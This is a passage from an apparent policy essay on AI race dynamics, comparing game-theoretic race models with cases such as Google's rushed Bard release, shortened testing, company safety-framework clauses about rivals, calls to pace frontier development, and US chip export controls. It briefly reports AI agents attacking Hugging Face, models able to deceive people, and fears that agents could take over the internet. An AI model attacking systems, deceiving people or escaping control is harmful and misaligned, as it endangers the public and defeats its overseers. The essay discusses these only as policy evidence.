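The Soviet program cut safety severely. From 1949, its plutonium plant in the Urals dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers downstream got their drinking water. The government chose to accept harm to catch up, as the AI race models predict for some laggards, but most of that harm fell on Soviet workers and villagers rather than on the government itself. Stalin's government also showed little regard for its citizens' lives in many projects that involved no race, so it is hard to say how much of the recklessness came from being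 behind.

The leader also misjudged the gap, but in the other direction. In July 1949, the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviets tested one eight weeks later. In January 1950, President Truman announced that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that several of the government's scientific advisers had urged it not to build. In Harris and Vickers's model, a leader works harder as its rival draws closer, and the United States did so within five months of learning that its monopoly was over.

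## What AI developers and governments have done with leads

AI companies have released few of their internal papers, whereas historians can read those of the Manhattan Project. Outsiders know about the companies' decisions mostly from leaks, which tend to reveal haste, and from company announcements, which tend to emphasize restraint. A few cases are still documented well enough to compare with the theoretical models.

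### Releases under pressure

In 2021, Google presented LaMDA, a chatbot that could hold an open-ended conversation, but did not offer it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red", according to the New York Times. In January 2023 the newspaper reported that an internal Google presentation proposed a "green lane" to speed up fairness and ethics reviews, and that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6 and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg later reported that an employee who tested Bard before its release had called it "a pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled a risk evaluation that found it unready.

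This is unusually good evidence that competition lowered a company's standards, because Google itself linked the two. It also fits *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which a laggard gambles when its technology is good enough to compete. Google's earlier caution is weaker evidence that a lead makes a company careful, because an unreliable chatbot could have damaged its very profitable search business. Google therefore had little reason to release one while no other company had.

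Later cases are harder to interpret. On January 17, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's o3-mini model would be out in about two weeks. On January 27, when a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was alarming investors, he wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, close to the date Altman had first given, so DeepSeek can't have changed that date by much.

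In December 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 beat its models on many benchmarks. Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone work on advertising, shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. The Verge had reported that competition brought the date forward. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but had not determined its timing. According to press reports, the order took effort away from advertising rather than testing. A company can evidently respond to a shrinking lead by giving up something other than safety, a possibility that most of the AI race models leave out.

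The evidence about testing time is more direct. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI's safety framework, revised later that month, relied on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews, so some of the reduction may reflect faster testing. Outsiders can't tell how much without knowing what the shorter tests missed.

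### Releases held back

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. It released the model in stages, ending with the full version in November. By then, other researchers had built similar models, so OpenAI had held the full version back for about as long as its lead lasted.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, the company said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic seems to have used its lead to be careful, but its restraint could not reassure a rival that expected a release at any moment. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT in late 2022 partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was developing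 a chatbot. *Racing to Ruin* describes a similar problem with restraint that rivals cannot see.

Companies in close competition have also taken precautions, which a comfortable lead can't explain. Bengio and colleagues report that several of them added safeguards to models released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

OpenAI went further in August 2026 and slowed development itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern. The company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI's next model, Astra, seemed close to the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Constantin (2026),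 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs.

The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards, and customers were using it by September 11. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause in training had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese article based on TechCrunch's reporting. That article dates the pause to September, although TIME had reported one in August.

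The attack on Hugging Face explains the pause better than OpenAI's position at or near the front of the field at the time does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident can make pacing possible by convincing firms that the danger is greater than they thought. But in the model both firms learn from the accident, whereas OpenAI slowed down first.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models by six weeks and says that no safety incident prompted the decision, which makes the delay a better example of a leader slowing down by choice. Six weeks is a little under half of the roughly three-month lead that Claude Fable 5.2 had on Epoch's index in November. Anthropic may have given up less than this suggests, because it could use the same staff and chips for other research in the meantime.

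### What the safety frameworks allow

AI companies' safety frameworks describe the precautions the companies will take as their models become more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all included clauses about rivals.

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

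- confirm that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition closely resembles the leader's behavior in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader reduces its safety as far as a reckless rival forces it to but remains slightly safer than the rival.

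The condition about overall risk could be hard to meet. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's system has a 20 percent chance of causing such harm, and that weaker safeguards would raise the chance for OpenAI's own system from 2 to 10 percent. If the two dangers are independent, the overall risk rises from about 22 to 28 percent. The increase is small only if the dangers overlap, for example if a criminal refused help by one chatbot can get the same help from the other. A system that escapes its developer's control adds a separate danger, whatever the rival has released.

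Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without such safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is close to the reasoning in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where a danger that exists anyway does not affect the decision. Anthropic also promised to make the case for regulation to the US government if it lowered its safeguards.

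Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to TIME, it dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic instead promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

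This resembles the models by Roussel and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh, in which a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down. But the promise is weakest in close races, because if two companies are nearly level and each believes the other is ahead, such a promise would not require either to slow down.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework took a third approach, under which Google's adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This most closely resembles the situation that Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", in which each side is willing to be careful if the other is. The framework doesn't specify how many competitors would have to adopt similar protocols, so a rival can't easily work out how Google would respond to its restraint.

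These clauses show that the companies expected rivals' behavior to affect their own, which they would have denied by promising fixed safeguards. The clauses don't prove that any company would lower its safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra despite close competition, and Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its framework.

### The calls to pace the frontier

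Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic discussed a joint pause at Davos in January 2026. Hassabis supported one only if every competitor joined, and Amodei saw China as the main obstacle. Amodei argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he and Hassabis could settle the pace of AI between themselves. Neither man had to give anything up to take these positions, because nobody expected every competitor to agree.

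In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic cofounder. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Siddiqui also reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. A slower pace might therefore have suited the company for other reasons.

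On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. Amodei was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. The essay proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
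- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act independently, so researchers could not have learned much about preventing such behavior. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a constant speed, so a year of waiting adds the same amount of safety whenever it happens. If Amodei is right, a leader should wait to use its lead until AI models are advanced enough to study but not yet capable of causing a catastrophe.

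Altman and Elon Musk backed the call the same day, according to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh list Hassabis among later supporters of the call. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman expected the shift toward safety to have a downside but thought it worthwhile.

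The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers of AI. On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

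Companies have made more progress on openness than on slowing down. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and in November OpenAI let in four outside organizations, which it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would include a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. Hours later, Altman and Brockman suggested a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as confidence in safety methods grows. They wanted common standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes that their proposal was less detailed than Amodei's and did not mention government.

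Fudenberg and Koh cite two critics of pacing, Cory Doctorow and an author named Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The suspicion is reasonable because a limit on everyone's speed would also make it harder to overtake the leaders, and Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to buy time without giving up commercial advantage. But a selfish motive would not make the limit useless, since some firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace even though they care only about profit.

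The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* doubts that all the leading developers can agree on how to pace AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports slowing down but objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of improving the industry's safety practices by leading it. In Mowshowitz's view, this strategy encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as to improve their practices, and Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a leading company has more influence but "also accelerates the field".

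### The argument for a wide lead

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, makes the best-known early argument that a lead gives developers time for safety. It says that if the United States were one or two years ahead of China when AI began to improve itself rapidly, the country could "cash in" part of the lead to spend longer on safety. With a lead of only two months, it would have no time to spare.

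Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports, so that American companies can slow down without China catching up. Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies already had a substantial lead in computing power, and that their main task was to avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

In Senate testimony in December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he argued that China already had the talent and the energy, so the race would be much tighter if it also had the chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting China's access to chips because this holds back its Chinese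 competitors, just as Nvidia has an interest in selling chips.

In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The following month, the government began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023, after Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the limits.

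The Trump administration relaxed some of these controls in 2025. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that security experts and former officials called the reversal "a strategic misstep". In December 2025, Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 chip in return for a quarter of the revenue.

The government has since moved to close another gap in the rules, which let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centers abroad and so use restricted chips without importing them. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it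 loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times.

If Moonshot is right, the rule could widen the American lead considerably. But the earlier controls preserved a large advantage in computing power and a smaller one in capability. Chinese models are still only months behind, partly because of distillation, published research and smuggling.

### The case against racing for a lead

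In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing to make catastrophes more likely, partly by leaving safety researchers too little time. They doubt that the winner could dominate the losers, so the prize may be smaller than supporters of racing believe. They also think international cooperation could deliver most of the benefits at much lower risk.

The first argument against the idea of a safety margin is that a country that builds a lead by speeding up its own development also brings dangerous systems closer, so some of the time it later spends on safety only replaces time it has already lost. Export controls avoid this problem by slowing the rival instead, but they may also make the rival more hostile and therefore willing to accept more risk.

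The race with China has also become an argument against safety rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the race to seek military partnerships and less regulation. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, for example, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk from AI. If policymakers accept that any delay is dangerous, they are unlikely to use even a long lead to improve safety.

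The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the United States and China has impeded an international safety framework. Events in 2026 suggest that competition and cooperation can coexist to some extent. The Center for American Progress urged the United States to raise pacing in talks with China that September, and Amodei reports that the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Two months later, the White House tightened the chip controls. But a hotline is a much smaller commitment than a limit on development, which neither country has accepted.

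Chip controls also protect a national lead, but no single company can safely use that lead to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were only about three months apart, so if either had stopped for a year to work on safety, it would probably have fallen behind the other, even if both had remained ahead of China. This is why Amodei's plan includes both export controls and an agreement among companies in democratic countries. Without the agreement, American companies could use up the time gained from the controls by racing each other.
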